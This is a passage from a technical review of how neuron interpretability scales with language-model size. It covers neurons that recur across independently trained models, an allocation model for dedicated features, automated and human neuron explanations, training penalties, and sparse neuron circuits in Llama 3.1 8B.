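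Some new models do have activations that are exactly zero, because they use squared ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) uses it in models of up to 30 billion parameters, following the design of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. *BitSparse* (2026) measures 82% zeros in a 162M model with squared ReLU and 93% in the 8B model Nemotron-H. These two models also differ in architecture and training, so the difference may not be due to size. The OPT count could be repeated directly on a family of squared-ReLU models.

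## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

Researchers can also look for dedicated neurons by running the same text through two separately trained models and finding neurons that fire in the same places. This doesn't require a list of features chosen by people, as sparse probing does, or a ReLU, as counting dead neurons does. Dravid and colleagues used this method on language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more of these recurring neurons, but they made up a smaller share of all neurons. The recurring neurons also looked more selective in larger models, on average, while the other neurons did not.

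These results measure the number and share of neurons that recur, not packing density. Most of the comparisons are between models that differ in both width and depth, and often in training data, but three small Pythia models make it possible to look at width alone.

### Why a recurring neuron might be dedicated

Two models that start from different random weights need not use their neurons in the same way. If a neuron in each of them fires on places in Japan, something in the training text probably made that feature worth a neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this idea before Dravid and colleagues did, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, and they give two reasons to expect that recurring neurons each respond to a single feature. First, the most important features get their own neurons in toy models, and the same features should mostly be important in models trained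 on the same text. Second, a neuron that mixes unrelated features is unlikely to form twice by chance. If features were assigned to neurons at random, two features that share a neuron in one copy of GPT-2 medium would have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing one in the same layer of another copy.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one copy, the paper finds the neuron in every other copy whose activations correlate with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship. The paper then repeats the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random linear combinations of them, and subtracts the best correlation in this second search from the best in the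 first. It calls a neuron universal if the difference averages more than 0.5 across the other copies.

Only 1% to 5% of neurons passed the test for recurring across models, and many of those were easy to interpret. One fires just after a comma, and another fires on places in Canada. Of the 26 letters, 18 have their own neuron. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word and is found mostly in the first two layers.

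Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and strongly negative offsets. This supports the previous section's suggestion that dedicated neurons, not just superposition, could explain the same combination in Pythia's early layers.

### How the matching works

Dravid and colleagues extended the search to models from different families, which differ in training text and design as well as in random seed. They call the neurons they find Rosetta neurons, after *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which introduced the method for vision models. For a pair of language models, it goes like this:

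1. Run about 10 million tokens of text through both models and record every neuron's activations.
2. Compute the correlation between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the second.
3. Keep a pair of neurons only if each is the other's best match.

Model families split text into tokens differently, so in the first step the method averages each neuron's activations over whole words before comparing them. For example, one model might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" while the other splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", which leaves no shared boundary inside the word. The second step requires a lot of computation. Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 neurons, so comparing it with a model of the same size takes about 275 billion correlations.

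The third step doesn't require a minimum correlation, so many neurons can match by chance, and the number of matches means little without a control. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, a given pair would be a mutual best match if its correlation was the highest of the 2N − 1 that involve either neuron, which has a probability of 1/(2N − 1). There are N² pairs, so about half of all neurons would be matched.

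Dravid and colleagues ran two controls. The first matched neurons between untrained networks with random weights. The second matched neurons between trained models but shuffled the text positions of one model, so each neuron kept its range of activations but no longer lined up with the other model's neurons. Shuffling left only about 20 to 100 matches, with no consistent growth with model size. The untrained Pythia models had between 51 and 143. Both counts are far below half of the neurons, presumably because neurons in the same model are correlated, so many of them share a nearest neighbour. Trained models of the same sizes have hundreds or thousands of matches.

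### More recurring neurons, but a smaller share

The main results come from 21 combinations of two or three models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The largest combination pairs OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. The growth exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 in the first section come from these combinations. For Pythia and OPT, Dravid and colleagues also relaxed the third step to accept neurons that were among each other's best few matches. This raised the counts but barely changed the exponent.

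Larger models from different families also differ in how much text they saw. To hold this fixed, Dravid and colleagues compared Pythia models with others of exactly the same size that differ only in random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a collection of such models, with ten training runs for each of five small sizes. The seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training text. These are the counts after the full 300 billion tokens:

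| Model | Layers | Width (m) | Neurons (N) | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 6 | 128 | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia 31M | 6 | 256 | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but ten times as many recurring neurons, so the share that recurs falls by more than two-thirds. A power law with an exponent of 0.68 fits the five counts of recurring neurons well. Subtracting the matches in untrained models of the same sizes would raise the tenfold increase to about elevenfold.

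The 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers, so the differences between them come almost entirely from width. Across these models, the width quadruples and the number of recurring neurons triples, which gives an exponent of about 0.8. From 70M to 410M, the number of layers quadruples while the width only doubles, and the exponent is about 0.6. Width may therefore add recurring neurons faster than depth does. But the steps are uneven. The first doubling of width adds 50% and the second adds 97%, and with one pair of runs at each size, we can't tell how much of this is noise.

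The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the trend. The counts stop changing much after about 50 billion tokens, and the exponent stays at 0.68 or 0.69 from then on.

After 2 billion tokens, the 410M models have 9,770 recurring neurons, nearly twice as many as at the end of training. The number falls to 3,787 by 21 billion tokens, then climbs back above 5,000. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models' predictions. Early in training, the predictions of models with different seeds become much more alike, and then they diverge. They later converge again only in larger models.

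This suggests that two models can have more matching neurons simply because they behave more alike. If so, part of the growth in the number of recurring neurons could come from larger models behaving more alike rather than from more features getting their own neurons. Greater similarity can't explain the falling share of recurring neurons, because it would raise that share.

### The count depends on the threshold

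The stricter test in the GPT-2 study gives a different trend. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, or about 1,530. GPT-2 medium has nearly three times as many neurons but only 1,253 universal ones, so both the number and the share fell. The two models have the same layer counts and widths as Pythia 160M and 410M, for which the looser rule gives a 64% increase.

GPT-2 small may be an outlier. Under the same strict test, Pythia 160M had about 460 universal neurons (1.26%), almost the same share as GPT-2 medium. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues considered whether universal neurons might become rarer in larger models, but left the question open because they had no larger models with several seeds.

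For Pythia 160M, the looser rule finds about seven times as many recurring neurons as the strict one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) varied the minimum correlation on five copies of GPT-2 small and found that 11.3% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Dravid and colleagues did not set a minimum correlation when they fitted their growth curve, so the number of strong matches could grow much more slowly than the number of all matches.

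The share did not rise under either rule. Part of the fall in OPT is due to dead neurons, which never fire and so can't correlate with anything. Their share grows with model size in OPT. This problem affects the seed comparison less because Pythia uses GELU.

### Are the recurring neurons more selective?

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues compared this direction with the output layer's direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, or about 50,000 scores for a Pythia neuron, and each score shows whether the neuron makes that token more or less likely.

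They summarised these scores by their excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis (see the toy-model section) minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few tokens score far from the rest. For example, if 10 of 50,000 tokens score 10 standard deviations above the mean of the others, which are normally distributed, the excess kurtosis is about 1.8. At 20 standard deviations, it is about 27.

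In Pythia, the average for recurring neurons rose with model size, while the average for all other neurons stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Dravid and colleagues call this growing separation between the two groups neuron polarization. In an earlier abstract, they described the recurring neurons as "increasingly monosemantic", but in the revised version they call the trend only "consistent with increasing monosemanticity".

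The evidence that kurtosis tracks dedicated neurons comes from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026). The paper compared random neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. The typical single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo. The test is not fully independent, because the single-concept neurons already stood out for the patterns in their vocabulary scores.

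Kurtosis also doesn't measure whether the tokens are related. The ten tokens in the example would give the same score whether they were names for days of the week or ten unrelated words. Because kurtosis covers only a neuron's output, a neuron that responds only to French text could have a low score if it slightly changes the probability of thousands of tokens.

Dravid and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the kurtosis of each neuron's input, taken just before the nonlinear function. The recurring neurons again had higher kurtosis in larger models, while the others stayed roughly flat. But this kurtosis also rises when a neuron fires more rarely, whether it fires on one feature or ten. A signal that is on for 1% of tokens and off otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 95, and one that is on for 0.1% has 995. If recurring neurons in larger models respond to rarer things, their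 kurtosis would go up even if they were no purer.

The average selectivity of recurring neurons could also rise because a smaller share of neurons recur in the larger model, about 5% in the 410M Pythia model compared with 17% in the smallest. Suppose selectivity has the same exponential distribution in both models, with an average of 1, and the most selective neurons are the ones that recur. The top 17% would then average 2.8 and the top 5% would average 4.0, even though the overall distribution doesn't change with model size. A fairer comparison would take the same share of neurons from every model.

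In this example, the average for the non-recurring neurons would also rise, from about 0.6 to 0.8. A fall among these neurons would therefore be better evidence of polarization than a rise among the recurring ones. Dravid and colleagues found such a fall in vision models. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. In larger models, the answer was yes for more of the recurring neurons and fewer of the non-recurring ones. In language models, the results for non-recurring neurons mostly stayed flat, which is weaker support for polarization.

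### A shift towards code and mathematics

The kind of text that recurring neurons respond to also changes with model size. For each recurring neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and sorted them into five types. They scored each type by dividing its share of these passages by its share of the whole text. Code makes up 12% of the text, so if 24% of the passages were code, its score would be 2.

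In Pythia, the recurring neurons' scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, while their scores for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift, but random samples of 1,000 non-recurring neurons did not. All Pythia models trained on the same mix of text, so the shift there didn't come from larger models training on a greater share of code.

This shift fits the allocation rule from the toy models, in which a wider network also gives dedicated neurons to less important features. The rule predicts the shift both for a fixed set of features and for a long tail, so we can't use it to choose between them. A neuron's 20 strongest activations can also be misleading, as they were for the "prime factors" neuron in the probing section.

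Dravid and colleagues tested one neuron in Pythia 6.9B more thoroughly, using a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of the collection's tokens. They used other text to pick the neuron, choosing the one that responded most strongly among the recurring neurons whose strongest activations were on JavaScript. They then ranked every function in the collection by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript portion contains.

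| Method | F1 for finding JavaScript |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Non-recurring neuron from the same layer | 0.09 |
| Recurring neuron | 0.98 |
| Asking Pythia 6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |

The recurring neuron did as well as the model's own answers. The researchers had picked the non-recurring neuron by the same procedure, and the ordinary text that activated it most strongly also looked like JavaScript, but on this collection it often responded to PHP.

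This is strong evidence that the neuron distinguishes JavaScript from Python, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP, but weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else, because the collection contains only code and the ranking averages over whole functions. The evidence also covers only one neuron, chosen because it looked promising. A typical recurring neuron may be much less specific. The best JavaScript neuron in a smaller model may be too, but Dravid and colleagues did not test one in this way.

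### A model of how neurons are allocated

Dravid and colleagues explain both the slow growth and the polarization with a short calculation, which assumes that features compete for a limited amount of isolation. The isolation of feature r, written sᵣ, is measured in the neuron where that feature is most prominent. It is the variance that the feature contributes to the neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. If sᵣ is 2, the feature accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

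A feature counts as dedicated if its isolation is at least some threshold τ, which must be above 1. Such a feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance. No two features can do that in the same neuron, so each dedicated feature has a different neuron.

Training is then supposed to maximise

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here wᵣ is the importance of feature r, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm comes from information theory, where it measures how much a noisy reading reveals about a signal. It makes returns diminish, so raising a feature's isolation from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The limit on the right comes from assuming that the total variance of the activations grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that every neuron has a little unavoidable noise.

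As in the capacity rule of Scherlis and colleagues, all features with some isolation have the same marginal benefit at the best allocation:

wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ) = λ

Suppose importance falls with rank as a power law, wᵣ = C · r^(−β), with β above 1. (The quantization model makes a similar assumption about how often pieces of knowledge are useful.) Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. At that rank the equation gives λ = C · r₀^(−β), and putting this back in gives

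sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above r₀, and zero for all the rest. Treating rank as a continuous number and adding up the isolation from rank 1 to r₀ gives the cutoff:

κN = (r₀^β − βr₀)/(β − 1) + 1

In a large network the r₀^β term dominates, so r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β). A feature is dedicated if (r₀/r)^β is at least 1 + τ. The number of dedicated features is therefore

D = r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β)

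This also grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is above 1.

With β = 1.5, κ = 1 and τ = 2, the cutoff r₀ satisfies N = 2r₀^1.5 − 3r₀ + 1, and D is 0.48 times r₀. The last two columns show how much of its neuron's variance a feature accounts for.

| Neurons (N) | Cutoff (r₀) | Dedicated features (D) | Share of neurons | 100th feature | 1,000th feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 150 | 1.5% | 82% | 0% |
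| 100,000 | 1,390 | 670 | 0.7% | 98% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,380 | 3,070 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 94% |

With 100 times as many neurons, there are about 20 times as many dedicated features, and their share falls to a fifth. The 100th feature was dedicated from the start and becomes purer. The 1,000th goes from no isolation to a neuron of its own. (Adding up whole features instead of treating rank as continuous lowers the counts of dedicated features by about a sixth at both ends of the table, and the trend stays the same.)

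The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has estimated β independently from text data, so the model hasn't really predicted the exponents. The agreement shows only that a plausible importance curve can produce them.

Dravid and colleagues also tested the model on synthetic activations with known isolation scores. Their matching procedure recovered the expected growth exponents to within about 0.05. This is a useful check on the procedure, but it doesn't test whether transformers allocate isolation this way, because the researchers built the allocation into the data.

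### The model assumes superposition

The calculation doesn't show that the non-recurring neurons become more crowded as models grow. Dravid and colleagues assume that represented features outnumber neurons at every size, reasoning that larger models usually learn from more complex data. Features below the cutoff don't get neurons of their own, so they must share neurons if the model represents them at all.

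The formula for D does not include the number of features the network represents. With a million neurons, the table gives 3,070 dedicated features whether the network represents ten million features or only the 6,380 above the cutoff. The count of recurring neurons would be the same in both cases, even though in the second the network has more than 150 neurons per feature and does not need superposition.

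The low kurtosis of the other neurons is also inconclusive. Crowded neurons should have low scores, but so should a neuron that makes a small adjustment to a large part of the vocabulary. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found an extreme case in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, a neuron with large weights that hardly favours any token over another. Increasing its activation makes the model less certain of its prediction but barely changes the order of the likely tokens.

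### Slow growth needs unlimited purity

The model's main result also depends on a less obvious assumption, that nothing limits the isolation of a single feature. Because returns never fall to zero, the most important features keep getting more of the budget as it grows. With 10,000 neurons and the values above, summing over whole features, the top feature gets 41% of all the isolation. Its neuron would then have to produce at least two-fifths of the entire network's activation variance. That seems unrealistic, but the same assumption makes the number of dedicated features grow slowly.

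If isolation instead can't go above 100, the point where a feature accounts for 99% of its neuron's variance, the top features soon reach this limit and the rest of the budget goes to features further down the list. The same calculation gives about 440 dedicated features with 10,000 neurons and about 44,000 with a million, a share of 4.4% in both cases. So with any fixed limit on purity, the dedicated share would eventually stop falling. Dravid and colleagues did not observe this in models of up to 30 billion parameters.

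The falling share could still have other causes. The limit might rise with size, or the budget might grow more slowly than the number of neurons. Larger models might also have more redundant neurons that the matching method fails to detect. We can't tell these apart from the counts alone, so a good power-law fit is only weak evidence for this particular mechanism.

### When a match is not a dedicated neuron

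Correlation over ordinary text mostly reflects a neuron's most common feature. Suppose two neurons in different models both fire on a feature that is present in 1% of tokens. Each also fires on ten rare features of its own, which together cover another 0.1% of tokens. If all the activations are equally strong, the correlation between the neurons is 0.91, so they would probably be counted as a match even though they share only one of the 11 features each responds to.

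Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found many universal neurons in GPT-2 that looked like duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, but very few had nearly identical weights. One possible explanation they give is that the apparent duplicates agree on common features but respond to different sets of rare ones. Another is that they are independent estimates of the same feature, which the model averages to reduce error.

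If duplicates represent the same feature, they distort the count in both directions. Several recurring neurons may represent only one feature, but the matching can also miss dedicated neurons. If each of two models has ten equally good copies of a neuron and chance decides which pairs match best, the earlier formula gives only about five matches on average. The share of recurring neurons could therefore fall because larger models have more copies, even if the share of dedicated neurons stays the same.

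The allocation model also assumes that the interference in one model is unrelated to that in another. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that Pythia 70M and GPT-2 small share some overlaps between seemingly unrelated features, and that interventions based on these overlaps also work on much larger models. These shared overlaps are hard to explain if polysemantic neurons arise purely by accident. They also mean that two models might form the same mixture of features, so a polysemantic neuron could recur.

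Recurring neurons are important to the models that contain them. Dravid and colleagues set 2,672 of them to zero in Pythia 160M, about 7% of its neurons. This worsened the model's predictions much more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. Nandan and colleagues also found a large effect in GPT-2 small. They report little change from removing all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. That result is surprising enough to need replication.

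This supports the idea that important features get neurons that recur, but losing a neuron that represents several important features would also do a lot of harm. A more direct test would be to take a random sample of recurring neurons from a small and a large model and check their full range of activations, including the weak ones, for unrelated features. Dravid and colleagues compared the strongest activations of a few randomly chosen recurring and non-recurring neurons and found that the recurring ones looked more coherent, but they treat this only as an illustration.

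### A vision model without the trend

In one model family in the study, Meta's DINOv3 vision models, the number of recurring neurons follows no clear growth law, although it rises steadily with size in the predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of the model's internal representations close to their values earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they did not train a version without it to check.

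A design or training choice may have mattered more than size, as with the missing dead neurons in OPT-350M. The language models in this study follow a more regular trend, but they are also similar to each other. All four families are transformers trained to predict the next token, and none had been trained further to act as assistants.

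## Evidence that single neurons matter less or are harder to explain in larger models

The recurring neurons in the previous section became more selective as models grew, but they are a small minority. In studies that sample neurons at random or average over all of them, automatic explanations of neurons get worse as models grow, and people find the neurons of very large models no easier to interpret than those of small ones. One group of researchers argues that models work better with fewer dedicated neurons. These studies measure averages and proportions, not how densely models pack features, and none of them separates the effect of width from that of depth.

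### Explanations written by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, automated the work of explaining neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test text.
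3. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A neuron shared by unrelated features should score badly. Suppose two features activate a neuron equally strongly, each on 1% of tokens and never together. An explanation that describes one of them perfectly scores 0.70. With ten such features, a perfect description of one scores 0.30. But a neuron dedicated to a single concept also scores badly if GPT-4 can't identify the concept.

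Bills and colleagues explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. According to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147, while directions optimized for the score averaged 0.718. The optimized directions were bound to do better, but the size of the gap suggests that the layer contains explainable features that don't line up with individual neurons.

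In OpenAI's study, explanations of neurons scored lower in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet". OpenAI suggests in its summary of the study that this may be because later layers are harder to explain, and scores do fall with depth inside a single model. If a neuron's score depends on how many layers come before it, a 48-layer model will have a lower average than a 12-layer one even if their first 12 layers are equally easy to explain. The trend would then be an effect of depth and might have nothing to do with width.

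Part of the trend could also come from the limits of the explainer model. Stronger explainers got higher scores, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. If neurons in larger models respond to subtler concepts, the same explainer will do worse on them whether or not they are polysemantic.

### How the average can fall while the best neurons improve

An average over all neurons mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Here is the invented example from the first section again, with explanation scores added:

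| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | 100, scoring 0.6 | 400, scoring 0.8 |
| Other neurons | 900, scoring 0.2 | 9,600, scoring 0.2 |
| Average score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The large model has four times as many dedicated neurons as the small one. These neurons are easier to explain, and the other neurons are no harder to explain. The average explanation score still falls because dedicated neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The polarization that Dravid and colleagues found in recurring neurons is therefore compatible with falling average scores.

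However, this effect is too small to explain a steep fall. In the example, the average would be 0.2 even if the large model had no dedicated neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the neurons that score at least 0.8 are about 0.3% of the total and contribute only about 0.003 to the average. If scores do fall steeply with size, ordinary neurons must be getting harder to explain too, either because more features share them or because GPT-4 can't describe what they respond to. Finding out what happens to the best neurons would require counting how many pass a fixed score at each model size.

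### Human ratings of random neurons

Human raters found no such decline in ordinary models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rated random neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that strongly activated it. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

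The main purpose of the study was to test SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each of the layer's values by its softmax weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest values. A feature that puts a value of 4 on one neuron and 0 on three others keeps almost all of its strength. If it puts 1 on each of the four, each drops to 1/4. This should push features towards having their own neurons. At each model size, raters saw 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

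| Share of neurons rated interpretable | 1 to 40 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | About 35% | 33% |
| SoLU models | About 60% | 42% |

If the share of neurons that look interpretable really is constant in ordinary models, their number grows in proportion to the total. But with 60 neurons rated per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The drop in the SoLU models is probably real. Elhage and colleagues don't know the cause, but they had the impression that neurons in the 64-layer model represented more sophisticated concepts, which a rater might not recognise in two minutes. In the larger SoLU models, unlike the smaller ones, neurons compete only within blocks of the layer, although informal tests suggested that this made little difference.

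The three raters were co-authors of the paper, and they didn't all apply the same standard. One rated only about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two, apparently because this rater was less willing to ignore weak activations. The authors have since become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it is monosemantic in general. The Bills scores that include randomly chosen text have less of this problem.

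SoLU's effect on performance may be more informative about superposition than the ratings. In preliminary experiments, models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was worse for larger models. If SoLU hurts performance by making superposition harder, larger models seem to rely on superposition more. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU removed the loss, but the researchers suspect it did so by amplifying small activations, which allows superposition again. This evidence is indirect, since SoLU could hurt large models for some other reason.

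Image models don't seem to get easier to interpret with size either. In tests with people on 767 units from nine models, interpretability did not improve with the size of the model or its training set, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

### Why one neuron may matter less

Elhage and colleagues also saw neurons split as models grew. A neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model seemed to become several neurons in a larger one, each for one character, such as "3", in hexadecimal numbers. Suppose one neuron handles all 16 hexadecimal digits in the small model, and 16 neurons handle one digit each in the large one. If the digits are equally common, removing one of the 16 neurons does about a sixteenth as much damage as removing the original neuron, even though each of the 16 is more specialised.

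This is one possible reason why removing a French neuron did much less harm in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues tested than in the smallest. Another group went further and concluded from that result that a decline in monosemantic neurons helps explain why larger models perform better.

### Does suppressing dedicated neurons help?

Wang and colleagues, whose measurements on random Pythia neurons appeared in the probing section, proposed this idea in an earlier paper, *Learning from Emergence* (2024). They reasoned that if larger models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, suppressing such neurons should improve a small model. They first tried this while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters, and then, in *Learning Towards Emergence*, while pretraining Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

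During training, they scored activations in the same way as for the random neurons, by how far each one lies from the neuron's mean, and penalised the highest 2% of scores in each of two middle layers. They then tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Average accuracy without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 46.7% | 47.8% |
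| Pythia 410M | 52.1% | 53.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 56.4% | 57.5% |

The gains are consistent but small. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random activations during training, gave the same average score as the penalty at 410M parameters. On ARC-Challenge, one of the three tests, every version of every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so differences on it mean little. The models also trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps.

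A bigger problem is that the penalty probably didn't act on neurons in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues applied it to the output of each transformer block, which is the residual stream. The layer sizes they give fit this reading. For the 2.8B model, the size is 5,242,880, which is the model's width (2,560) times the number of tokens in a Pythia training passage (2,048). There is no strong reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to represent single features.

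The score also doesn't measure whether the inputs that activate a neuron are related. To validate it, Wang and colleagues took the ten most monosemantic neurons that sparse probing found in each model. These neurons scored much higher on their own feature than on other inputs, and higher than random neurons did on their best feature. So the score rises for dedicated neurons but, like kurtosis, it would also rise for a polysemantic neuron that rarely fires. The penalty is best understood as discouraging rare, large activations, and it might help for reasons unrelated to monosemanticity.

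Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They first dispute the trend with model size, using the product of input weights and offset that Gurnee and colleagues had used to look for superposition. By this measure, GPT-2 large and XL are more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B is less monosemantic than all three. In Pythia, the 410M model looks more monosemantic than the 6.9B model, but the 1.4B model looks more monosemantic than the 1B model. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width and training data, so width can't explain the difference between them.

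These results show no steady trend in the weight measure with size. They are weaker evidence that monosemanticity also lacks a steady trend, because the universal neurons in GPT-2 suggest that neurons dedicated to one feature can score like neurons shared by several.

Yan and colleagues then studied how a single model changes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. DPO raised monosemanticity in the early layers of three GPT-2 models, by the weight measure. Llama 2 7B has no offsets, so they instead compared its activations on 1,000 different inputs and found that DPO made them less alike. Adding a training term that pushes activations further apart improved the results of preference training. They conclude that developers should encourage monosemanticity.

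But activations can become less alike without neurons becoming more dedicated. A rotation like the one in the first section can make dedicated neurons polysemantic without changing the angle between any two activations, so comparing activations across inputs can't show whether features line up with neurons.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Rare, large activations | Weights and offsets, or how much activations differ between inputs |
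| What they change | A penalty during pretraining | Preference training, with or without an extra term |
| How they judge the model | Accuracy on general questions | How well it learns people's preferences |
| Their advice | Suppress monosemanticity | Encourage it |

The two groups measure different things, and both of their training methods could work. Pushing activations apart might help a model learn preferences, and limiting rare, large activations might help with pretraining. We couldn't tell from either result whether dedicated neurons are good for a model, because neither group checks how many features the neurons respond to before and after the change.

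### Small circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model

More recent work shows that single neurons can still matter a great deal in a fairly large model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a particular behaviour. Their main test is whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the model still chooses correctly, the remaining neurons are enough for the task. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's activations and checking that the ability disappeared.

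About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. The model has 458,752 neurons. The circuits of neurons did as well as circuits built from the units of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often use these units because they expect neurons to be too polysemantic.

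Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those studies used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, as expected if the nonlinear step makes features more likely to line up with neurons. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap.

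In a second task, the chat version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only that neuron's strength made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions. Removing the French neuron from the slightly smaller Pythia 6.9B had almost no effect, but that experiment measured the average loss on all French text, and a neuron that is decisive for one narrow task can still make little difference to the average.

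However, each neuron in a small circuit could also respond to many features unrelated to the task. In the Dallas example, 257 neurons contributed strongly, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Even some of those descriptions are only loosely related to the neuron's apparent role. For example, one of the neurons that help the model say "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

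Arora and colleagues did not test whether circuits shrink or grow with model size, so their paper isn't evidence about scale. They repeated the agreement test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B only to check their main finding. They suggest that model design matters, because gated MLPs may let a model hold more features while still using few neurons at a time, and mixture-of-experts layers directly limit how many neurons are used at once.

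### Models trained to be interpretable

The most direct claim that scale helps comes from a company, Guide Labs, and concerns models built for the purpose. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models with an extra module between the last transformer layer and the output. The module splits the model's final vector into three parts:

- known concepts, from a fixed list of more than 33,000 that the company used to label the training text
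- other concepts, which the model discovers during training
- a remainder

The models learn to predict text and detect the labelled concepts at the same time. Training also discourages the first two parts from containing the same information.

Guide Labs trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and fitted four measures of interpretability to the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

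m(P, D) = e ± (a/P^α + b/D^β)

Here e is the value that a measure approaches at very large scale, and α and β determine how quickly it gets there. All four measures improved with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept the known part more distinct from the discovered part. Both improvements depended mainly on the number of parameters. How well the learned concepts matched their human labels depended mainly on the amount of training data.

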